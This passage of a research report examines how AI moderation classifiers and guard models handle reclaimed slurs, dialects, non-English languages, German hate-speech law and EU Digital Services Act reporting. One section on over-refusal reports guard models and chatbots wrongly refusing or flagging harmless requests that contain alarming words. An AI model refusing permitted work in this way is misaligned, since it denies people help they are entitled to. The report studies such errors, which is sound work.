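WildGuard flagged nearly all the derogatory texts too, so its verdicts barely depended on how a slur was used. Its accuracy was 37%, the lowest in the audit. Labeling every text "reclaimed" would have been 59% accurate, and only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. Across all three slurs, agreement with the community's labels (Cohen's kappa) ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 and was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, only Llama 3 did better than chance, with a kappa of 0.04.

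Models built for moderation were not consistently better or worse than their general-purpose counterparts. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, WildGuard did worse than WildLlama, and the other two pairs were close. Whether a reclaimed slur stays up may depend on which model a platform uses, as with the arbitrary differences between classifiers described earlier.

The failures seem to come from both the policies and how models apply them. Affectionate use of a slur within a group doesn't demean anyone, so Llama Guard should have allowed it under its own policy. ShieldGemma's policy is ambiguous because it bans racial slurs but allows positive references to the groups those slurs target. WildGuard doesn't output which category a text violates, so its errors can't be traced to a rule.

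However, the evidence that the models misapplied their policies is weaker than it looks. The labellers assumed that the author belonged to the group, but the moderation models weren't given this information, and the same words from an outsider could be an attack. WildGuard was designed to judge requests to a chatbot, and these texts aren't requests. The models also date from around 2024, so newer ones may do better. The audit is a good reason to test these models before using them on posts, but it doesn't show how often they would be wrong if they were told whether the author belonged to the group.

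### Why following a rule against slurs can cause errors

HateCheck, a set of test sentences from 2021, contains "That's only natural for a queer like you" and "We fought hard for queer rights." If a policy treats "queer" as a slur and bans slurs outright, a classifier that follows the policy flags both. Both flags are correct under the policy, but in the judgement of the people it is meant to protect, the second is a false positive caused by the rule itself.

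Lists of banned words also miss hate speech that contains none of those words. Sabadin and colleagues tested a simple filter based on a published list of offensive words. In English, it flagged 52.7% of harmless sentences that resemble hate speech and missed 60.7% of hateful sentences that contain no slurs or profanity.

### Adding exceptions and context

One remedy is to write an exception into the policy. Chance and Chang amended ShieldGemma's policy to state that reclaimed language is not a violation, and the model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed slurs rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

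But the model also became less likely to flag derogatory uses of slurs. Its average violation score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the drops were almost equal (0.15 and 0.13), and for the b-word, the score fell more for derogatory uses. Raising the threshold would have had a similar effect. Testing whether the exception did anything more would require comparing the two policies at thresholds that catch the same share of derogatory texts.

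For the models that answer in writing, Chance and Chang replaced a short prompt with one that defined reclaimed and derogatory use. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 improved, while Llama 3 and WildLlama got worse. The longer prompt also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the community, so that instruction, rather than the definitions, may explain some of the improvement.

The models' explanations also repeated the prompt's wording, whatever the verdict. The word "reclamatory" appeared only in the longer prompt, yet it became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. A moderator reading such an explanation could wrongly conclude that the model had considered the exception carefully.

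Other studies also suggest that exceptions and context help. Majumdar and colleagues found that detailed rules with exceptions roughly halved the number of flags on random Bluesky posts, but they didn't break the errors down by group. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which people were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect.

A post often lacks the context needed to judge it. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from a sibling planning a surprise or from an adult grooming a child. Telling the two apart requires knowing who is writing to whom and what else they have said, which means analysing more private conversation. An exception for reclaimed slurs might require a platform to record or guess its users' race or sexuality. Chance and Chang suggest sending cases that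 depend on the speaker's identity to human reviewers instead.

### Dialects

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters that check prompts for image generators. GPT-5.4 rewrote each of 4,616 standard American English prompts, 2,400 of them harmless, in five dialects.

One filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English. The rate rose to 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, barely changed in Indian English and fell to about 8% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the harmless prompts in standard English, but it caught 30% of the harmful ones. Its detection rate was 4.6 percentage points lower in Jamaican English and 3.1 points lower in African American English. A dialect that one filter over-blocks can therefore get weaker protection from another.

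To check whether the filters were reacting to unusual spelling in general, the researchers added random typos to the standard prompts. They added enough to make the prompts differ from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did, as measured by a language model. Dialect changed the flag rates by up to 28 points more than typos did. Retraining NSFW-T on equal amounts of each variety removed the bias, which suggests the training data was the main cause.

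A second AI model translated the dialect prompts back into standard English to check that their meaning had survived. This check doesn't show that real speakers would write the prompts that way. In one example, "soft window light" became "soft light comin' through da window", and the toxicity score of the whole prompt rose from 0.07 to 0.69. If the rewritten prompts exaggerate the dialects, real speakers may face a smaller penalty.

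None of these filters takes a written policy as input. A brief search found no dialect audit of models that do, so it is unclear whether they have the same problem.

### Languages other than English

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, three of them guard models, in eleven languages. In each language, they used 882 to 973 harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it, and about 140 hateful sentences with no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. Native speakers wrote or checked the sentences. They ran the guard models on all the hateful sentences and a sample of the harmless ones. The table shows results for two of these models in four languages.

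| | Qwen3Guard-8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard-8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both models flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed the most hate speech there. An audit that measured only false positives would have ranked Hindi as the best-served language.

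The researchers also say that PolyGuard wrongly blocks Arabic speakers the most. This isn't well supported, because the gap between its highest and lowest false-positive rates was 12.3 points, and their shuffling test found that chance would produce a gap of 12.6 on average. The differences in missed hate speech are much too large to be chance. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the gap was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected from chance.

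A different threshold wouldn't solve the problem in Arabic or Hindi. PolyGuard gave a hateful sentence a higher score than a harmless one 87% of the time in English, but only 59% in Arabic and 54% in Hindi. Guessing would give 50% in any language. Native speakers averaged 86% accuracy on the Arabic sentences and 92% on the Hindi ones, with hateful and harmless sentences weighted equally. French speakers did worse, labelling 55% of the supposedly harmless French sentences hateful, so some of the reference labels are open to dispute.

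These guard models were designed to check requests to a chatbot, so the test shows how they would perform if a platform used them on posts instead. Sabadin and colleagues work for or advise a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour, which gives them a commercial interest in showing that existing filters rely too much on wording, but they published their code and each system's verdicts.

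Guard models can also perform much worse in some languages than in others on the task they were built for. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, the smaller model wrongly flagged 23.9% of safe multilingual prompts on average, but about two-thirds of those in the South and Southeast Asian language groups. A model five times as large still flagged 60.7% in the South Asian group and 52.6% in the Southeast Asian group. *HaloGuard 1.0* compares these rates with 4.3% for English, but that figure comes from different benchmarks. In the multilingual test itself, the smaller model flagged 22.1% of safe English prompts, about the same share as in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, so the gap was concentrated in the South and Southeast Asian groups.

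*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a successor that checks a chatbot's answers. Its developers tested a multilingual version on 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages. It wrongly flagged 1,482 harmless answers (a false-positive rate of about 6%) and missed 360 harmful ones (a miss rate of about 7.5%). The miss rate was 22.2% in Hindi, compared with 4.6% in English.

### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

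Over-refusal tests check whether a chatbot or its guardrail rejects harmless requests, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", because they contain alarming words. This example is from XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. OR-Bench is a larger collection.

Some studies count a chatbot's refusals, and others count a guard model's flags. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) counts refusals, using a second model to decide whether each answer to a safe XSTest prompt is one. If that model's verdict can't be read, the study counts the answer as a non-refusal, so its over-refusal rates may be slightly too low.

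Recent guard models do fairly well on XSTest. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.8% for a guard called ARBITER, or 12 of the 250 safe prompts. With so few prompts, the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a 9.05% rate for its own guard on an over-refusal test and calls this lower than ARBITER's. The two papers can't have used the same mix of prompts, so the published rates don't show which guard over-blocks less. The precision and recall in the second paper imply about ten harmful prompts for every harmless one, whereas XSTest has more harmless prompts than harmful ones.

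*HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard flagged 22 of 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench (2.2%) and 11 of 805 ordinary prompts (1.4%), a difference small enough to be chance. Two other guards flagged almost nothing in either set, which the paper attributes to their more permissive detection rules.

*BabelSafe* shows why such low rates need to be read alongside recall. It uses rules from AI regulations and policy documents in 13 language settings, and pairs each request that breaks a rule with a harmless version made by editing it slightly. It also includes longer requests in an official style, some harmful and some harmless. The table shows results for three of the models.

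| | Short requests: harmless flagged | Short requests: violations caught | Long requests: harmless flagged | Long requests: violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 27% | 94% | 0% | 72% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 3% | 34% | 1% | 3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI's moderation service has the lowest false-positive rate but is useless for enforcing these rules. Only gpt-oss-safeguard had the relevant rule in its prompt, so the comparison is unfair to the other two. Its false-positive rate on short requests is still 27%, which is high for a model given the rule. Some of those flags may be correct, since people agreed with only 81.6% of the labels in a sample from the whole benchmark.

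### How automated enforcement changes a community

Having a model take over moderation has effects that error rates don't measure. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that moderation is also part of how a community governs itself. Volunteer moderators discuss difficult posts, hear appeals and revise the rules as local norms change. If a model applies the rules, volunteers may lose the experience they need to revise them well.

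The paper also warns that a community may start writing its rules for the model instead of for its members. Cisco's method, in which staff revise a definition wherever models disagree about it, shows how easily this can happen. Moderators may also keep the prompt secret so people can't get around it. And because AI companies train models to put their own instructions above a customer's, a community may not fully control how its rules are applied. The paper concludes that models should only assist human decisions, partly because a model can't take responsibility for them.

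The main reply is that people can read and revise a written policy, whereas the rules a traditional classifier has learned are hidden in its parameters. Chance and Chang's audit offers some support for this, because they could influence only the models that had a policy or definitions in the prompt. But they didn't try to change Llama Guard 3's instructions, and a later version of Llama Guard made fewer errors on Bluesky posts when researchers gave it the platform's policy.

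Members can't tell how the model applies published rules just by reading them. ShieldGemma's revised policy explicitly exempted reclaimed slurs, but the change also made the model more lenient towards derogatory ones. Members would need to see error rates for different groups, or at least a sample of decisions, to notice such a problem.

The workshop paper contains no experiment, so its predictions about lost expertise are untested. A study could follow similar communities, only some of which adopt automated moderation, and compare how often members revise the rules, how many appeals succeed and whose posts are wrongly removed. Volunteers might keep more of their expertise if a model suggested decisions that they had to confirm, though they could start approving its suggestions without much thought.

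Asking the public to help write the rules is another way to give people more influence, but there is little evidence about its effect on errors. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. In a multiple-choice test of social stereotypes, a model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's own. The experiment didn't involve a moderation classifier, so it doesn't show whether public input would reduce wrongful flags.

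## Evidence on whether rule-following models stay within the law

A post can break a platform's policy and still be legal, and a platform can judge a post correctly but handle the case unlawfully. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) discusses a German post that used the slur "German potatoes" for ethnic Germans and called them a degenerate, subhuman race that deserved to be wiped out and replaced. If a platform bans dehumanising attacks based on nationality, a model that flags this post applies the policy correctly.

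The same model would be wrong to report the post as criminal incitement, at least on von Cossel's reading of the law. Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code covers inciting hatred or calling for violence against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group or a section of the population, but only "in a manner suited to causing a disturbance of the public peace". Von Cossel argues that the post doesn't meet this condition because Germans are the majority in Germany and face no realistic threat of exclusion. The case is contested, so a court might disagree.

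If the platform deletes the post and tells its author that it was illegal under section 130, the deletion follows the policy but the explanation is wrong. If software alone then rejects the author's complaint, the platform breaks EU law, even though the post violated its policy.

Offensive but legal posts are common. In a dataset of German tweets that von Cossel cites, labels for general toxicity outnumber labels for illegality by roughly nine to one. If every illegal tweet is also toxic, a classifier that flags exactly the toxic tweets has a precision of about 11% as a filter for illegal content.

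### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act covers the moderation of both illegal content and content that breaks a platform's own terms. The table lists the Act's main requirements for automated moderation, taken from the legal text published by the Council of the EU.

| Article | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 14(1) | Describe its moderation policies and tools, including algorithmic decision-making, in clear and public terms |
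| 14(4) | Enforce its restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights |
| 15(1)(e) | Report at least once a year on its use of automation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" |
| 16(6) | Handle reports of illegal content in a timely and non-arbitrary way, and disclose any automated processing |
| 17(3) | Give the author reasons, including the facts relied on, any use of automation, and the law or contract term applied |
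| 20(6) | Decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, "not solely on the basis of automated means" |
| 21(2) | Engage in good faith with certified out-of-court dispute bodies, whose decisions are not binding |

None of these articles requires a person to make the first decision. A model may delete a post by itself if the platform meets its other duties, such as giving reasons and letting the author complain. Small companies are exempt from the reporting and complaint rules unless they run a very large platform.

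A model that reads a written policy can name the rule a post broke, which helps a platform give the reasons that Article 17 requires. But those reasons must include the facts and circumstances "relied on in taking the decision", and a rule that a model quotes after its verdict, as in the Bluesky experiment, may not be the real basis for that verdict. Unpublished rules could also be a problem under Article 14(1), which requires platforms to provide information about any policies used in moderation but doesn't specify whether that includes the full text of a model's prompt.

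It is also unclear what "non-arbitrary" means for a classifier. Gomez and colleagues found that verdicts depended on a random seed more often for texts on LGBTQ topics than for texts labelled misogynistic or misandrist. They base their legal argument on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which allows restrictions on expression only if they have a basis in law and are necessary. The covenant mainly binds states, but the Digital Services Act applies similar principles to companies.

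According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of very large services it supervises directly in August 2026. It designated Reddit and Roblox as online platforms and ChatGPT as a search engine. The right to complain under Article 20 applies to online platforms, so this designation alone doesn't let ChatGPT users contest a blocked prompt.

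### What precision and recall mean in law

The Act doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues draw on a related law, the EU's AI Act, to argue that platforms should report precision and recall separately. The AI Act also requires "accuracy" from high-risk systems, but according to the expert guidelines that inspired it, accuracy may not be the best measure, and F1, false positives and false negatives are alternatives. Wei and colleagues conclude that "accuracy" doesn't have to mean the share of correct verdicts.

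Wei and colleagues then connect each kind of error to a right in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. If a model wrongly classifies a post as illegal and the platform removes it, the platform interferes with the author's freedom of expression (Article 11). Precision tracks this error by measuring the share of removals that are correct. If the model misses illegal hate speech, the platform fails to protect people from discrimination (Article 21), which recall tracks by measuring the share of illegal hate speech the model catches. The removal threshold therefore balances the two rights, and publishing both figures would let people see that balance. Measuring recall also costs money, which affects the platform's freedom to conduct a business (Article 16), so the researchers looked for ways to reduce the labelling it requires.

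Precision is an imperfect measure of a classifier's effect on free expression. It rises when illegal posts become more common, even if the classifier is as likely as before to flag a lawful post. A regulator concerned with individual authors would also need the false-positive rate.

Low recall doesn't prove that a platform has broken the law. A platform can become liable for an illegal post if someone reports it and the platform doesn't act, but it may not know about most of the illegal posts its classifier misses. The rights affected by a missed post also depend on the offence, since a missed fraud has little to do with discrimination.

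There is still reason not to rely on a single figure. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026) tested models on German tweets, about 13% of which were labelled as criminal insult or defamation. The table compares a prompted model with a smaller one fine-tuned for the task. Its counts are for 1,000 tweets, 130 of them illegal, and are calculated from the published precision and recall.

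| | Illegal tweets caught | Illegal tweets missed | Lawful tweets flagged | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, prompted | 96 | 34 | 120 | 85% | 0.73 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, fine-tuned | 56 | 74 | 24 | 90% | 0.74 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 130 | 0 | 87% | 0.47 |

The prompted and fine-tuned models have nearly the same macro-F1, but the prompted model flags five times as many lawful tweets, and the fine-tuned model misses more than twice as many illegal ones. The prompted model is also less accurate than a system that flags nothing. A platform that reported only accuracy would look best with the fine-tuned model, even though it misses most of the illegal tweets.

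### Quoting the law often doesn't help

Detailed platform rules made models more accurate on Bluesky posts, but there is weaker evidence that quoting a statute helps. In *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?*, Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025) asked four models whether each of 150 invented posts resembling real hate speech was punishable under section 130(1). Some prompts only named the section, some quoted it, and others split the question into steps and added definitions from court decisions. The table shows how well the models agreed with legal experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

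| | Section named | Section quoted | Steps and definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Phi-3 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Quoting the statute didn't improve agreement for any of the models. The paper also gives 0.29 for Qwen 2 with the statute quoted, which would still be no improvement. Experts had a kappa of 0.79 on the same task. Laypeople reached 0.31 with the statute alone and 0.48 with a guide that divided the legal question into steps. Dividing the question helped laypeople more clearly than it helped these models. The guide and the posts come from *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020), which took its definition of incitement from German case law.

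Ludwig and colleagues then replaced section 130 with sections that were irrelevant or didn't exist. The correct answer was now always no, and a model that always gave it would have a kappa of 0 against the experts' labels for section 130. But when the prompt only named section 123, which covers trespass, Command R+ had a kappa of 0.52, higher than with the correct section. With section 1000, which doesn't exist, the kappa was 0.41. The model's answers evidently depended on whether a post was hateful rather than on the law in the question.

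Quoting the irrelevant sections largely fixed this for Command R+, whose kappa fell to between 0.03 and 0.07, while Qwen 2's stayed between 0.16 and 0.34. The legal text therefore made Command R+ much more responsive to which law applied, but no better at applying the right one.

The models also often gave the same answer to two opposite questions. In separate prompts, the researchers asked whether a post was protected by freedom of speech and whether it was punishable. Random yes-or-no answers would match for half of the posts. Command R+ gave matching answers for 60% of posts when the prompts named the law and 34% when they quoted it. For Qwen 2, the figures were 27% and 38%.

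Many errors concerned what the post did to a group rather than which group it targeted. In the tests of individual elements, Qwen 2 recognised calls for violence fairly well (a kappa of up to 0.68), but both Qwen 2 and Command R+ did little better than chance at recognising incitement to hatred. Laypeople also found incitement harder to recognise than calls for violence.

### Checking each part of an offence separately

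Those models date from around 2024, and the test was small. In 2026, von Cossel published a larger test on posts from the same dataset, with six models and three methods. The shortest prompt named section 130(1) and asked for a yes-or-no answer. A long prompt quoted the statute, defined each part of the offence, explained how the parts fit together and told the model to work through them in order.

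The third method, Rulemapping, used similar legal material but asked the model a separate question about each part. A program then combined the answers. In simplified form, the rule is:

Punishable = (incites hatred OR calls for violence) AND could disturb the public peace AND targets a protected group

The table gives precision and recall on 868 posts for which two lay labellers had reached the same verdict.

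| | Section named | Full legal text | Rulemapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% / 89% | 49% / 69% | 86% / 89% |
| GPT-4o | 37% / 91% | 34% / 99% | 83% / 84% |
| GPT-o1 | 34% / 100% | 36% / 100% | 80% / 82% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28% / 100% | 37% / 93% | 48% / 91% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 34% / 95% | 37% / 94% | 75% / 50% |
| GPT-5 mini | 33% / 97% | 29% / 100% | 73% / 14% |

With either prompt, more than half of every model's flags were wrong. The published figures imply that about 79 of the 868 posts were punishable. When the prompt named only the legal section, GPT-4o caught about 72 of these and wrongly flagged about 123 others. With the full legal text, it caught six more but wrongly flagged about 30 more. Rulemapping caught about 66 and wrongly flagged about 14.

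The full legal text raised precision for four of the models and lowered it for two. Making the verdict depend on every part of the offence brought a larger improvement. Given a long prompt, a model can conclude that a post is punishable even after finding that a required part of the offence is missing.

This strictness can also make a model miss violations. If an offence has three required parts, and a model recognises each of them 90% of the time, independently of the others, it catches only 73% of violations:

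Recall = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

GPT-5 mini's recall with Rulemapping was only 14%. The paper's summary highlights precision of 80% to 86% and recall of 82% to 89%, but only three of the six models reached those levels.

The main test was also easier than real moderation because it excluded the 132 posts on which the lay labellers disagreed. On 102 expert-labelled posts, GPT-4o with Rulemapping flagged eight of the nine punishable posts and wrongly flagged five others, a precision of 62%. With the long prompt, it wrongly flagged 22. Nine punishable posts are too few for a precise estimate. Von Cossel works with the Rulemapping Group, whose method German courts and law firms use commercially. She also refined the questions on about 50 other cases.

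Both kinds of prompt often led models to flag Holocaust denial. Section 130(3) bans such denial, but the models had to apply only section 130(1). Some of these posts may therefore have been illegal. A platform would have been right to remove those, but would have given their authors the wrong legal ground. Rulemapping makes such mistakes easier to find because it records an answer for each part of the offence, though it doesn't show why the model gave that answer.

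### Results for insult and defamation

Gnadt and colleagues tested four open-weight models on insult and defamation and found that more legal detail helped on average. Average macro-F1 was 0.534 when the prompt named the relevant legal sections, 0.567 when it described the offences, 0.559 when it listed six legal steps, and 0.592 when each step had its own prompt. The benefit varied by model, and the best model did better with all six steps in one prompt than in separate prompts.

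Adding eight labelled examples raised the average from 0.495 to 0.574, slightly more than adding legal detail did. The choice of model mattered far more than either. GPT-5.5 improved from 0.440 with the simplest prompt to 0.716 with the most detailed one, but the detailed prompt also contained examples, so it is unclear how much the legal detail contributed.

The studies differ in their models, offences and use of examples, which could explain why legal detail helped in one and not in another. In every study, models flagged too many lawful posts. Even with the best prompting method for each model, the four models in the defamation study had precision between 18% and 45% and missed between 26% and 57% of the illegal tweets. Gnadt and colleagues conclude that such models are suitable for choosing posts for human review but not for moderating alone.

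Even a better model may not be able to tell whether a post is illegal, because the post often doesn't contain enough information. Under a labelling scheme for German defamation law, labelling starts with whether a tweet disparages an identifiable person or group, then whether it states a fact or an opinion. Opinions are judged by weighing free expression against the target's honour. Factual claims are not judged further, because a court would need evidence of whether they are true. German prosecutors also usually pursue insult and defamation only if the victim asks them to.

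Whether a post is illegal can also depend on the country. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024) reproduces the Greek law on incitement, which lists sexual orientation, gender identity and disability. The Greek law requires the incitement to endanger public order and expose the targets to danger. Germany's section 130(1) has a different list and a different test, so a prompt based on German law isn't enough to determine whether a post is illegal across the EU.

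### What accuracy figures from platforms can show

Platforms have to report indicators of accuracy, but they can calculate very different figures from the same records. If a model removes a million posts, 50,000 authors complain and the platform restores 10,000 posts, the platform could report an error rate of 1% of removals or 20% of complaints, neither of which is the model's true error rate.

According to Wei and colleagues, an early draft of the European Commission's reporting template asked for an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate" without explaining how to calculate them. The Commission discussed the reports with the largest platforms and search engines on 2 December 2026 (event notice, *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*).

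Some companies also publish prevalence, the share of content on the platform that breaks its rules. Facebook has reported figures such as two posts in 1,000 for hate speech. If a company also publishes how many violations it removed, outsiders can estimate recall by comparing that number with the violations still visible.

Wei and colleagues estimated what share of personal attacks moderators removed in six Reddit communities in December 2022. In r/politics, moderators had removed 0.77% of comments, and about 7% of the visible ones were personal attacks. Even if every removed comment was a personal attack, moderators removed only about 10% of the attacks.

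In r/legaladvice, the same calculation gives an upper limit on recall of 84%, but this is much less informative because moderators there had removed 7.65% of comments, many for being off topic. If only a tenth of the removed comments were personal attacks, recall would be about 34%. The estimates show that outsiders can obtain a useful upper limit on recall with a few thousand labels. But they combine human and automated moderation and concern community rules rather than the law, so they don't measure whether Reddit complied with the Act.

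### Why reversal rates mislead

Article 15(1)(d) requires platforms to publish how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. The share of complaints that led to a reversal isn't the share of all decisions that were wrong, because people choose whether to complain. The table shows an invented platform before and after it makes complaining easier, and assumes that every complaint is decided correctly.

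| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Complaints about wrong removals | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Complaints about correct removals | 1,900 | 9,500 |
| Reversal rate | 34% | 14% |

The share of wrong removals is 5% in both cases. The reversal rate could fall because more people with weak cases complain, or rise because fewer do, even if accuracy doesn't change. A fall could therefore be mistaken for better moderation.

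The European Commission found the reporting tools on Facebook and Instagram too complicated. About a year later, Meta committed to making it easier to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions in the EU (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, writes that the promise averted a fine but left other problems unsolved, including wrongful account bans. The Commission's dispute with Meta was about procedure, so a perfectly accurate classifier wouldn't have prevented it.

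Users can also take a case to an independent dispute body. Glismann (2026), in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, reports that one such body, the Appeals Centre Europe, had found platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases, including wrongful removals and failures to remove. The centre described "striking and recurring problems" (translated from German). This is good evidence that platforms' own checks miss some mistakes, but the count alone doesn't give an error rate. Even a rate based on all the disputes would cover only cases that users chose to bring.

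Fees affect which cases reach dispute bodies. Article 21(5) requires these bodies to be free for users or to charge only a nominal fee. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) report in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that all eleven certified bodies are free for users and that platforms pay regardless of who wins. They argue that this rewards the number of cases over their quality and call for empirical research. Free access helps people who couldn't otherwise challenge a decision, but it may also bring in more weak cases, which would lower the reversal rate.

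The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, found that the system works but is still developing. It identified problems with fees, deciding which cases are eligible, telling users about the system, sharing information between platforms and dispute bodies, and how platforms carry out decisions. All but the last can affect the reversal rate. For example, if a dispute body decides for the user because the platform didn't send the disputed post, the result reflects the platform's lack of cooperation, not the accuracy of its classifier.

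Reversal rates also reveal little about AI models in particular, because Article 15(1)(d) doesn't require platforms to separate complaints about automated decisions from complaints about human ones. Platforms must disclose any use of automation in their statements of reasons (Article 17) and send those statements to a public database (Article 24(5)). Researchers can therefore count automated decisions, but they can't check whether a decision was right without seeing the post, which the statements don't have to include.
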